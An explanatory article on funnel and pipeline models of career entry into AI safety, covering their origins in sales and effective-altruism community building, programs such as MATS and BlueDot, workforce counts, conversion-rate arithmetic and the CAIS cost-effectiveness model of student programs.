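# Funnel and pipeline models of talent development in AI safety

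## What are funnel and pipeline models of a career field?

Funnel and pipeline models describe how people enter a field as a series of stages, with some people dropping out between stages. Education researchers have long used them for careers in science, and companies use them for customers and recruits. AI safety covers research, policy and supporting work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The models are a common tool there for planning field-building, the work of bringing people, money and institutions into a field.

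A funnel model describes how a large audience narrows, stage by stage, to a few committed people. The image comes from sales, and the Centre for Effective Altruism later adapted it to its own recruits. A funnel tracks the size of an audience and the depth of its interest. For example, many people have heard of the risks from AI, fewer have read about them, and fewer still would change jobs because of them. These stages don't have to be courses or posts. A pipeline model describes how people move towards a job through an ordered series of programs or positions.

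The two models also imply different expectations about loss. A funnel narrows by design, since most of an audience will never work on AI safety and isn't expected to. A pipeline is supposed to deliver everything that enters it, so any loss looks like a fault. People who think in terms of funnels therefore tend to want a larger or better-chosen audience, while those who think in terms of pipelines look for the stage where people drop out. Field-builders often combine the two models, drawing several funnels (videos, books, student clubs) that feed into one pipeline of courses and fellowships.

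Both models use the same measurements. A stage is any point at which someone can count people. The conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who reach the next within a stated time, and the drop-off is the share who do not. Suppose 200 people finish an introductory course and 30 of them start a research project within a year. The conversion rate is 15% and the drop-off is 85%. If 300 people began the course and the organisers count from that point instead, the same 30 people give a rate of 10%. A two-year limit would raise either rate by including people who took longer to start a project. A conversion rate is therefore hard to interpret without its starting group and time limit.

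A leak is drop-off that someone thinks was avoidable. Some of the 170 people who stopped in this example learned enough to decide that the work was not for them. Others stopped because nobody told them what came next, or because they took a single rejection as proof that they lacked the ability. Only the second group counts as leaks, and a headcount doesn't show how many people are in each group.

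The bottleneck is the stage whose capacity limits how many people come out at the end. If fellowships have 100 places and 1,000 well-prepared applicants, another introductory course will produce more applicants but hardly any more fellows. The stage with the worst conversion rate is not necessarily the bottleneck. Very few people who hear about AI risk go on to take a course, simply because hearing about something takes so little effort.

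### One student's route in 2026

A hypothetical second-year computer science student first hears about AI risk from a video, a podcast or a friend. She then reads *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It explains how humanity could lose control of its future to highly intelligent AI systems, or how a dangerous group could use such systems to take and keep power. This stage requires only some of her attention.

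The next step is a university group or an introductory course, which is a part-time reading and discussion course for newcomers. A group on her own campus typically takes an evening a week and some reading. Online, she could take BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour course that runs over six days or six weeks. For each of its six units, she would read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call with an expert. BlueDot expects participants to know the basics of how developers train a language model, and offers a two-hour primer to those who don't. It describes its work as "a talent pipeline, not just a course", and its staff scout for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships.

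At this point the student knows the vocabulary but has no research to show. The usual next step is a part-time research project. SPAR, run by the field-building organisation Kairos, and AI Safety Camp both publish lists of projects, and neither pays its participants. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg, who has spent months applying in AI safety, mostly without success, describes the work of choosing a project as reading mentors' pages, project after project. Graduates of BlueDot's course can instead apply for its Project Sprint, in which they produce a first piece of work with an expert's help.

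*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* says the project should build two kinds of skill. One is research itself, which means understanding papers, finding questions, designing experiments and noticing when the results contradict each other. The other is the engineering needed to run those experiments. The roadmap concentrates on empirical research, which involves hands-on experiments with AI models. It estimates that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do this kind of work. A student with weak engineering skills might add ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London that covers travel, housing and meals, and requires Python and basic university mathematics.

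The fourth stage is a fellowship: a selective program of some months, usually paid and mentored, meant to lead to a job in the field. The best known on the technical side is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), where each fellow does research full-time under a mentor. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a directory dated November 2026, gives these terms for MATS and three others:

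| Fellowship | Place | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley or London | 12 weeks, with an optional extension of 6–12 months | $1,250 a week |
| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | £15,000 |
| ERA | Cambridge, UK | 10 weeks | A stipend, plus meals and transport |
| Astra | Berkeley | Five months | $8,400 a month |

For a student who prefers policy to experiments, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a three-month fellowship in which each fellow works on one research project. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes the fellowship as open to both people early in their careers and established professionals new to the subject.

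Applying to a fellowship takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) contains one applicant's log for MATS, which totals 22 hours: 4 on the general application, 13 on separate applications to individual mentors' streams, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. The applicant also needed two references, and received no offer. Fixed application windows add further delay. Larkin gives a closing date of 6 September 2026 for the MATS cohort that starts on 19 January 2027, so a student who discovered the program in mid-September would have to wait for the summer round. AI Safety Camp's window for team applications was barely two weeks in November. Even a student who does everything right can take more than a year to get from a first course to a first fellowship, which is one reason a conversion rate needs a time limit.

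The last stage is a job, perhaps on a technical safety team at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or at a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. BlueDot tells its students to expect jobs at AI companies to require both technical fluency and a clear sense of which problems matter most. Some positions are partway between a fellowship and a job. MATS, for example, now has a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with their own long-term agenda. It takes up to 30 people a year, at salaries of $155,000 to $285,000.

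Some people follow a route like this. ERA's *Our Fellows* profiles an MIT undergraduate who became interested in the field through the university's AI alignment group, researched jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its own rules) in a campus laboratory, and became an ERA fellow.

The boundaries between stages are less settled than the imagined student's progress suggests. *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants* contains a grid that sorts programs by how much they expect of an applicant. It puts LASR Labs and ERA, both paid fellowships, on the same level as SPAR and AI Safety Camp, and reserves the top level for MATS, Astra and a few others. The post describes the placement as "somewhat vibes based", but where the boundaries fall affects the count of people who advance. Someone who goes from SPAR to LASR Labs has advanced a stage if fellowships form their own stage,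 but has moved sideways on the grid. People also take the steps out of order. Some apply to the most selective fellowships first, take on an unpaid project if they are rejected, and then apply again. Astra states that it requires no earlier experience in AI safety.

### How many people work in the field

The pipeline leads to a small workforce. The most detailed public count, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The person who compiled it estimated 400 for 2022, 300 of them technical. For the 2025 count, they searched for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited the organisations' websites and estimated the relevant staff at each. This produced lists of 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, with a few, such as OpenAI, on both.

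The 1,100 are therefore people at organisations that one person recognised as doing AI safety work. The list leaves out university researchers who study the same problems under another label, as well as many Chinese groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated its technical staff at 18, while the list had 10. Other errors push the count up. The list has 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The compiler drew up a new dataset for 2025, so some of the growth since 2022 may come from a more thorough search.

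In spring 2026, there was still no reliable headcount for that year, and the other figures in circulation are looser. 80,000 Hours estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI, wherever they work. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd told a reader he was confident that the number working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) was "thousands rather than tens of thousands", and that newer estimates existed but were unpublished. At the low end, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. That remark drew on a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies, so it leaves out most of the nonprofits, universities and government offices included in the larger counts.

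Different definitions probably explain much of this spread. The 1,100 figure is best read as a low estimate for late 2025, with the wider field somewhere in the low thousands. On either count, so few people are at the end of the pipeline that its rates are unsteady. The MATS residency alone, at its full intake of 30, would equal almost 3% of the 2025 count.

### Three uses of the models

People use funnels and pipelines to describe how careers in the field progress, to find the weak stage, and to decide what to fund. They often use the same diagram for all three purposes, although each requires different evidence.

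The pipeline model is accurate as a description if most people now working in AI safety took a course, then did a project and then a fellowship, but it describes only some of them if many came straight from a machine-learning company or a government ministry. To check, a researcher would have to ask the people who now hold the jobs how they got there. A program's list of its own alumni wouldn't be enough, because it leaves out everyone who came another way.

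A stage is weak if changing it alone would lead more people, or better-suited people, to reach the end. A low conversion rate isn't enough to identify such a stage, because few people may pass to the next stage for different reasons. The next program may have no room, its organisers may be selective, or most of the people waiting may never have been very interested. More places would help in the first case but might do nothing in the last.

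A funder also needs to know a program's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If all 40 fellows in a fellowship find work in the field, but 30 would have done so anyway, the fellowship added 10 people, and its cost per added person is four times its cost per fellow. The number added is lower still if some of those 10 took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. Counts of people at each stage don't include either correction, so a funder can have an accurate funnel and still fund the wrong program.

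## How did field-builders come to use these models?

The funnel came to AI safety from sales, through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible. Around 1900, writers on advertising began to describe a sale as a sequence in which the seller wins attention, holds interest, creates desire and prompts action (AIDA). *The origin of AIDA* (Iwamoto, 2024) credits Frank Dukesmith and Arthur Sheldon with the model. Most accounts say E. St. Elmo Lewis invented it in 1898, and *The Business Book* has that date in its timeline, but Iwamoto searched digital archives and found no evidence for this.

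The picture of a funnel came a little later. William Townsend used it in *Bond Salesmanship* in 1924, though *The Business Book* dates it to a 1949 textbook by Arthur Peterson. Townsend's funnel described how a salesman leads a single customer from a broad set of facts to one favourable decision, whereas the modern sales funnel describes many possible buyers. Marketers kept using such models without much evidence that buyers pass through the stages in order. Vakratsas and Ambler reviewed more than 250 papers in 1999 and found little support for the idea.

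### Awareness and inclination

By 2015, effective altruists were asking how a young movement should divide its effort between recruiting and its actual work. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) approached the question with a model that places people along two axes instead of in stages. Awareness is how much a person knows about the movement, and inclination is how favourably they view it, or would view it if they knew more. Over time, most people's awareness rises, and some become friendlier or more hostile as they learn. The movement consists of the people who are high on both axes.

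Organisers can work on either axis. Publicity makes more people aware of the movement, while advocacy reaches fewer people but improves their opinion of it. If the movement will eventually reach a fixed size whatever anyone does, recruiting can only bring its growth forward, and Cotton-Barratt values it like this:

Benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it one day ahead of schedule, so each of the 90,000 people still to join contributes an extra day of work. That adds up to about 250 years of work, or about 25 years per recruit. The estimate depends heavily on the movement's eventual size, which nobody knows. It falls to about 2.5 years per recruit if the movement levels off at 20,000 members, and rises to about 2,500 if it levels off at 10 million.

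The case for publicity weakens if recruiting can also change the movement's eventual size. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 that would grow to a million, and a controversial stunt that brings in 300 people at once but puts off 1% of everyone who might ever join. The stunt looks worthwhile at the current size, when 1% is only 100 people, but at full size 1% is 10,000 people. Bringing growth forward by a month adds about 30 million days of work, but over the 20 years after growth stops, the missing members would have contributed 73 million.

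In a foreword added in November 2017, Cotton-Barratt wrote that the article had left out something important. Large movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, and some people can contribute far more to a given problem than others. For some problems, the ideal community might therefore be quite small, made up mostly of people who are very well placed to help. The next set of models put more weight on this argument for selective recruitment.

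### The Centre for Effective Altruism's funnel

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement's groups and conferences, published several models of its work in spring 2018 and announced them in its *CEA update, May 2018*. An overview, *Models of Community Building*, lists five, including two related ones, the concentric circles and the funnel. The awareness/inclination model led CEA to conclude that it should not aim only to raise awareness. In practice, it tried to inform people who were already well disposed, since it found opinions harder to change than knowledge. The fidelity model favours conversations and detailed writing over mass media, because ideas lose their nuance when they spread quickly. The three-factor model treats a person's impact as the product of their resources, their dedication and what CEA calls realization.

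The circles sort people by engagement, which CEA's *The Concentric Circles model* defines as a mix of familiarity with the movement's ideas, willingness to act on them and involvement with other members. The funnel uses the same six levels and adds a plan for moving people inwards. CEA suggested thinking of the circles as the funnel seen from above.

| Level | Who belongs to it | How CEA helped people to the next level |
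|---|---|---|
| Audience | People who have not engaged but might like the ideas | Not a focus, apart from a newsletter and support for local groups |
| Followers | People who find the ideas plausible but do not act on them, usually after a couple of hours' contact | Local groups, Giving What We Can (an organisation that encourages donations), smaller "EA Global X" conferences, online content |
| Participants | People who understand the core ideas and want to act on them, usually after a couple of days | The main EA Global conference and internships at CEA |
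| Contributors | People willing to make significant sacrifices, usually after weeks or months | Grants, individual coaching and outreach events |
| Core | People who have dedicated their careers and most of their resources to the cause | No direct effort, though CEA ran some events for leaders |
| Leadership | Core members who run major organisations or lead the movement's thinking | Last level |

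Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) staff used the example of a shop to explain how a funnel can help set priorities. If the shop has a slick payment page but no visitors, it should work on attracting visitors. They decided CEA's own weak point was near the other end of the funnel. They thought many contributors were willing and able to work full-time on the world's most pressing problems but needed skills and contacts. CEA therefore put most of its effort into helping contributors become core members. According to *CEA is Fundraising for 2019*, it used the funnel to plan both 2018 and 2019, and concentrated on the bottom in 2018. CEA based this choice on its impression of its own community. Its account of the funnel doesn't give the number of contributors or the rate at which they became core members.

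CEA admitted that the comparison with sales was imperfect. Unlike customers, who rarely meet one another, members of a community influence whether others become more involved. A newcomer who has misunderstood the ideas can pass the misunderstanding on, so accuracy matters at every level, including those where CEA did little. CEA also wanted to be more cooperative than some businesses are with their customers.

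The levels don't measure how much good someone does. Centre for Effective Altruism staff gave the example of Bill Gates, who had probably done more good than nearly everyone in the movement but was outside its core because he was not very involved. Agarwalla and Khandelwal, among others, later criticised the funnel for what it leaves out.

### Student groups and acceptable losses

*A Model of an EA Group*, a guide on the EA Funds website, adapted the funnel for students. Its version has four stages: introducing people to the ideas, developing their motivation and knowledge, deep engagement, and long-term engagement, which mainly means a high-impact career. People leave either at the bottom, as committed members with such careers, or through "leakage" at any point before that.

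The guide treats leakage as undesirable but also as "an inevitable consequence of prioritization", because organisers have limited time. In the time it takes to persuade one doubtful student that the ideas might be reasonable, an organiser could draw up a detailed career plan with an already committed member. On this view, getting a few people all the way through the funnel matters more than getting everyone to the next stage. The balance depends on the group, since a new one may have nobody near the bottom to help.

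The guide also proposed a measure for each stage, such as attendance at introductory events, one-to-one meetings, books handed out and career plans written. It warned that organisers could improve these numbers without achieving anything, for example by giving books to people who didn't want them. As an overall measure, it suggested the number of members who were in priority careers or intended to enter one. It also acknowledged that concentrating on the people with the highest potential works against building an inclusive and diverse community.

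At least one group put this into practice within months. In August 2018, *Harvard EA's 2018–19 Vision* (O'Keefe 2018) set out a year of activities planned around the question "How will this activity move people further down the funnel?" Cullen O'Keefe, the group's president, wanted less work on donation pledges and more one-to-one meetings, and suggested that larger groups appoint an organiser for each stage of the funnel. The plan defined core members roughly as people who give the movement's considerations at least 80% of the weight when choosing a career. Holly Elmore, who commented on a draft, thought the plan seemed to make effective altruism into a secret society, and asked whether the group was just a feeder for the movement's organisations.

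### The first alignment courses and mentorships

AI safety had its own community within effective altruism in 2018, but few organised ways to join it. That changed in 2021, when organisers in Cambridge set up a course on aligning AI systems with their makers' goals. Open reading groups there had done little for members who already knew the subject well. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, put together a curriculum, and ten leaders of local AI safety groups signed up to try it between January and March so that they could teach later rounds. Ngo taught half of them for seven weeks, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, taught the other half. By November, according to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, the latest round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

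The course soon supplied people to a second program. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) explained in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* that it wanted more people working on alignment theory, and it ran a trial of what became the MATS fellowship. The organisers asked the course's mentors to name promising participants, interviewed the nominees, and paid those they chose to work 10 hours a week for six weeks. Hubinger was the trial's only mentor, and each scholar finished by explaining and extending an existing piece of research.

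*Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, 2021 notes by a field-builder named Chris, describes how Hubinger made time for mentoring. SERI handled interviews and logistics, so he only had to spend half an hour a week on each of 14 scholars. He then halved the group and gave each remaining scholar an hour, which kept his total at seven hours a week. Hubinger hoped that other researchers would copy the arrangement. SERI MATS listed 17 mentors for its winter 2022 cohort.

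Chris's interviewees disagreed about what was holding the field back:

- Hubinger thought that training was the hardest part, because people need to question someone who already understands the problem, and reading alone doesn't allow that. He also wanted a new organisation to house researchers, since none of the existing ones could grow quickly.
- JJ Hepburn, who ran the advice service AI Safety Support, suspected the difficulty of assessing people. Reviewers worried more about choosing a bad candidate than about missing a good one, and some capable people had nothing to put on an application. Someone who came 53rd for 50 places could miss the credential needed for the next round as well.
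- Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, was running a bootcamp to turn strong programmers into machine-learning engineers. He expected to hire two research engineers for every researcher.
- Remmelt, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, found it hard to get mentors to return. Participants had been proposing projects that didn't interest them, so the next camp would let mentors choose the problems.
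- A former researcher named Richard, who had left the field, called money the biggest barrier.

One interviewee, Janus, questioned whether wider outreach was safe, since news of the risks might draw more people into building powerful AI than into making it safe.

Chris warned that the interviews were not a random sample and that he had avoided approaching very senior people. He also gave less weight to the popularity of proposals to expand the field, because so many of the people with opinions on them were trying to get into it. It isn't possible to tell from the notes which obstacle was the largest, but they show that the discussion had moved a long way since 2018. Most of the obstacles were shortages of mentors, money, places or reliable ways to judge applicants, and hardly anyone complained of a lack of commitment.

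### From levels of commitment to named programs

In *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, Alejandro Acelas (2025) divides this history into three periods. Before 2016, writers argued that AI safety mattered and identified problems to work on, in works such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. From about 2016 to 2021, those writers and their most engaged supporters began doing the work themselves. Much of it may have had little direct effect, but it left behind organisations, contacts and people who knew how to run a program. From 2022, as AI drew wider attention, the field could turn that interest into careers through MATS, BlueDot, ARENA and the safety teams at Anthropic and DeepMind.

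Acelas calls this a "simplified story" and asks readers what it leaves out. The order of events is plausible, and the MATS trial fits it well because the trial needed both a course to recruit from and a researcher able to mentor. But Acelas assumes the pipeline succeeded and doesn't compare it with any other field. The boom in AI might have brought many of the same people into AI safety without these programs.

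By 2026, a single organisation could run several stages. Kairos, founded in mid-2024, first supported university groups through a program called Pathfinder and then took over SPAR. It later launched the Generator Residency for generalists, who run operations, programs or organisations rather than doing research, and took over the Global Challenges Project, a series of workshops for people considering a career in AI safety or biosecurity. In January 2026 it had three staff, and its strategy was to build programs that could take on extra participants cheaply.

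That year a participant in the Generator Residency mapped the whole route into the field and listed the places where it might be losing people. The map borrows the language of leaky pipelines, which has a longer history in research on science careers. Its main entries are these:

| Stage | Suspected leaks | Suggested repairs |
|---|---|---|
| First hearing about AI safety | Videos and books often don't tell people where to learn more. University groups struggle to find new leaders. | Ask the people who make them to recommend a next step. Start more groups. |
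| Starting to care | Some people never get to a conference or retreat. Some mentors give poor advice on what to do next. | Hold events for a wider range of people. Give mentors shared advice to fall back on. |
| Building skills | Rejected applicants lose heart. Some people who win places care little about the risks. | Send beginners to BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR before MATS. Spend program time on why the risks matter. |
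| Choosing a job | Some people go from fellowship to fellowship. Others don't know what a generalist is. | Explore training in other skills. Publish the stories of successful generalists. |

The author was unsure how serious many of these leaks were, and described some as speculation by people who had completed or run programs. The list is useful as a set of things to investigate, but it gives no evidence of how many people the field loses through each leak.

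The map ends with a job, while CEA's funnel ended with commitment to a movement. The two overlap, because CEA's core members had dedicated their careers to doing good and many of them worked for the movement's organisations. But CEA's core also included people who took well-paid jobs to donate, and they would not appear at the end of a pipeline into AI safety work. An engineer who joins a company's safety team for the salary would appear there, but would have been far from CEA's core.

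The stages changed in the same way. CEA's contributors were people willing to make significant sacrifices, and an organiser could only guess who was willing. Records show who has finished a BlueDot course or received an offer from MATS, so a program can count these people and calculate a conversion rate. Motivation is harder to see in those records. The 2026 author worried that some fellows cared little about the risks, and that a model might teach people to treat getting a job as the goal.

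Named programs also make the route look more orderly than it is. One reader of the 2026 map, a mid-career grantmaker, had known vaguely about AI safety for years but became serious about it only after seeing a job advertisement on LinkedIn. The reader applied, was rejected, and then took a BlueDot course.

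## How does the arithmetic of a pipeline work?

Once programs keep records of who applies and who finishes, a field-builder can estimate how many people a pipeline will deliver. The basic formula multiplies the size of the audience by the conversion rate at every stage:

Output = audience × rate 1 × rate 2 × rate 3 × …

In an invented example, ten thousand people read an article about AI risk, and 10% of them take an introductory course. Of those 1,000 people, 20% apply for a fellowship. The fellowship admits 5% of its 200 applicants, and 80% of its 10 fellows find jobs in the field.

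10,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 8

Because the formula is a product, doubling the audience, the course rate, the application rate or the admission rate gives 16 people. The job rate is already 80%, so it can't double, and raising it to 100% would add only two people. The formula therefore draws attention to low rates, which have the most room to rise.

The formula also assumes that people move in one direction and never come back after a rejection, an assumption that more elaborate models don't require. A bigger problem is that the formula treats the rates as independent of one another.

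### When places are limited

Suppose the fellowship has money and mentors for exactly 10 people. If organisers double the number of course-takers to 2,000, the fellowship gets 400 applicants and its acceptance rate falls to 2.5%. The output doesn't change:

10,000 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.025 × 0.80 = 8

The course has had a record year, but the field has gained nobody. Someone using the old 5% rate would have expected a gain of 16 people.

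More places would not necessarily help either. Suppose mentors accept only applicants who meet a certain standard, and 5% of applicants do. The calculation then becomes:

Output = (places or qualified applicants, whichever is fewer) × job rate

With 200 applicants and 10 places, the output is 8. Doubling only the applicants or only the places leaves it at 8, but doubling both gives 16. Economists call inputs like these complements, because more of one makes the other more valuable. A grant to the course and a grant to the fellowship could each look worthless on its own, yet together double the output.

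Extra applicants can still improve who gets in. If a program with 10 places draws 400 applicants instead of 200, it admits 2.5% of them instead of 5%. If ability among applicants follows a bell curve and the selectors judge it perfectly, the average ability of those admitted rises slightly, from about 2.1 to about 2.3 standard deviations above the applicant mean. The gain is smaller if the selectors make mistakes or the additional applicants are weaker than the first 200.

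Fixed places also mean that a low acceptance rate isn't necessarily a leak. The 5% in this example is 10 places divided by 200 applicants, and it would fall if more people applied. Each program's rate also falls when people apply to several programs. If the same 200 people apply to five fellowships with 10 places each, each fellowship accepts 5% of its applicants, but if nobody takes more than one place, 50 of the 200 people, or 25%, become fellows.

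A low rate can occur alongside a shortage of candidates. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants. Those few tend to get several offers, so an organisation can receive many applications and still struggle to hire, and more applicants of the same kind wouldn't solve its problem.

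### The average person and the next person

A conversion rate is an average over everyone who entered a stage. A funder thinking of expanding a program needs the marginal rate, which is the rate among the people the expansion would add.

Suppose a course has 50 places and 20 of its participants go on to a project. The organisers double the course by admitting the next 50 people on their list, and 25 of the 100 participants now go on to a project. The average rate has fallen from 40% to 25%, which still looks respectable, but the 50 extra places produced only 5 more people who went on, a marginal rate of 10%. The marginal rate of another expansion might be even lower.

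The average can also underestimate a program's contribution. 80,000 Hours points to a large gap between the best and second-best candidates for many jobs, so a program that finds one person for a position nobody else could fill may contribute much more than its average. When the number of places is fixed and many applicants qualify, an extra strong applicant takes a place that someone else would have filled. The field gains the difference between what the two would contribute in that place, plus any safety work the displaced person does elsewhere.

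### The Center for AI Safety's model

So far, the arithmetic has counted people, as if every job and every year of work had the same value. In 2023, a model built for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and field-building, tried to allow for these differences. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* sets out the method and compares four programs:

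- The Atlas Fellowship gave selected high-school students a scholarship and a 10-day program on rationality, with some AI safety content.
- MLSS was CAIS's own summer course on machine-learning safety for undergraduates, which it had already discontinued.
- The student group was a composite of expensive, intensive groups at top universities, and it included some PhD students.
- The undergraduate stipends paid students who had found a chance to do safety research.

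The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of research, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning field. The scientist works at peak productivity, does the work now and stays in AI. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Work that differs from this standard counts for more or less, so a year by someone twice as able is worth two QARYs, and a year on a topic half as relevant is worth half of one.

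Over a whole career, the calculation is:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI) dt

The integral multiplies the five quantities in brackets at each moment of the career and adds up the results from year 0, when the program starts, to year 60. Ability and scientist-equivalence, a weight for the person's role (explained below), are outside the integral because the model keeps them constant over time.

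The model calculates this total twice, once with the program and once without it. The difference is the program's counterfactual effect. The model then divides this effect by the program's cost in millions of dollars.

#### Ten students and $200,000

The model's first example is deliberately simple. A program spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates who will graduate in two years and work until year 60, a career of 58 years each. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. All have average ability and stay in AI at peak productivity, and the model applies no time discount. They would work on adversarial robustness with the program and on something irrelevant to safety without it.

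Each student is then worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the program and nothing without it. The 10 students together are worth 11.6 QARYs, and dividing by the cost of $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per $1 million. This matches the length of the career only by coincidence.

The program in this example doesn't create any researchers. The students have the same 2% chance of success with or without it, and the whole benefit comes from changing what the successful ones work on. The number of alumni in research jobs would be the same either way, so counting them wouldn't measure this benefit.

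#### Pipeline probabilities and role weights

The full model replaces the flat 2% with a short pipeline. A student has to pursue technical safety seriously, for example by getting a relevant research internship. She may then enter a top PhD program. Finally, with or without the PhD, she has to find a position at a well-known research institution. The model multiplies the probabilities of these steps, as in the basic formula.

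They also weight the positions at the end. A research scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1. People who finish a PhD might become scientists, professors, engineers or none of these, and the builders estimate their expected value at about 0.67 scientists each. The weight on professors matters a great deal, since a 5% chance of becoming one would contribute 0.5 of that 0.67.

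To continue with invented numbers, suppose a student has a 30% chance of pursuing safety seriously and, if she does, a 20% chance of entering a top PhD program. Through that route, she is worth 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.67, or about 0.04, of a scientist after the PhD.

#### The results

The builders add their assumptions in stages, which makes it possible to see what each one does. All the results in this table are in QARYs per $1 million:

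| Program | Budget | Cost and number of students | Adding job chances and role weights | Adding ability and relevance | Adding productivity, leaving AI and time discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course (MLSS) | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

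The four programs are in the same order in every column. Cost per student put the stipends first and Atlas last before any assumptions about jobs or talent were added. Those later assumptions mostly changed the gaps between programs. The stipends started nearly level with the student group and ended more than twice as cost-effective.

The last column shows by far the largest fall. It accounts for lower productivity early in researchers' careers, some researchers leaving AI, and a 20% yearly discount on future research. These adjustments cut the student group's figure from 2,800 to 140, a factor of 20. The figures for the summer course and the stipends fell by a factor of about 50, and the figure for Atlas by about 70. The student group's figure fell least because its PhD students would soon be doing research, while Atlas participants were still at school.

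For comparison, the builders estimated the value of paying researchers directly to study trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. They estimated that funding a talented scientist for one year at $500,000 would produce 170 QARYs per $1 million, and funding a PhD student for five years at $250,000 would produce 35. By these estimates, the stipends produced more QARYs per dollar than either option, and the student group produced nearly as many as the scientist.

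A QARY is a unit of judged value, so one person's work in a single funded year can produce 84 of them, a result that one commenter couldn't understand. The hypothetical scientist has 10 times average ability and works on a topic 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so the year is worth 100 QARYs before small deductions for time and productivity reduce it to 84.

### First guesses and objections

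The builders described most of their assumptions as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought", then adjusted for consistency and to reconcile the views of CAIS staff and outside practitioners. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss the numbers for their program, so the builders leaned towards optimism about it. They intended the results to support decisions without settling them, and they warned that the model might omit effects that turn out to be crucial, such as interactions between programs.

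Another commenter asked what the role weights and ability differences were based on, and which inputs came from CAIS's own opinions and which from evidence such as participant surveys. Someone who had looked through the published code found every ability setting equal to one and asked where the tenfold ability in the comparison cases came from. The final table is hard to judge without these answers, because the weights affect the results as much as the conversion rates do.

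Relevance is the most contentious input. The model's builders calculated that two plausible views of it could make results differ by a factor of 1,000. In the model, a 10% chance of moving someone from irrelevant work to a topic rated 100 has the same value as a 1% chance of moving them to a topic rated 1,000. Researchers disagree about which topics matter, and tracking alumni will not settle that disagreement.

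The results changed much less when the builders varied the other inputs, and only one change shifted any program's result by a factor of three or more. But the builders raised or lowered the chances of getting a research job by only about a third, which partly explains why the results were so stable. If a course's real conversion rate were a tenth of the guess, its value could fall about tenfold.

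The model also covers only technical research, so it assigns no value to a student who becomes a policy adviser or goes on to run a fellowship. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* acknowledges this limit, which is especially unfair to Atlas because that program had broader aims. Funders who calculate a cost per career avoid some of the contested weights but have to decide which careers to count.

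### What a delay costs

A 20% yearly discount means that research done a year from now is worth 80% of the same research today. The losses compound:

| Years until the research happens | Value compared with research today |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

Work that starts in three years therefore counts for about half. Sam Holton applied the same discount to an estimate that AI Safety Camp produced 333 QARYs per $1 million. The discount reduced ten consecutive years of research to about 4.5, and Holton counted only half of the alumni as scientists, lowering the estimate to roughly 75. A three-year wait before the alumni entered the field would roughly halve that figure.

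The discount also changes the simple example with 10 students. Each student's 58-year career, starting in two years, is worth only about 2.9 years of work done now, so the program produces 2.9 QARYs per $1 million instead of 58. If the students were younger and couldn't start research for six years, the figure would be about 1.2. At this discount rate, most of the program's value comes from what participants do in the first few years after it.

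CAIS based its 20% discount rate on how research fields grow. New topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so an early researcher can influence many who come later. CAIS thought that if interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, had arisen a year earlier, the field might have had 20% more researchers. It also considered 30% plausible. The rate has little effect on how most of the student programs compare, but the student group ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

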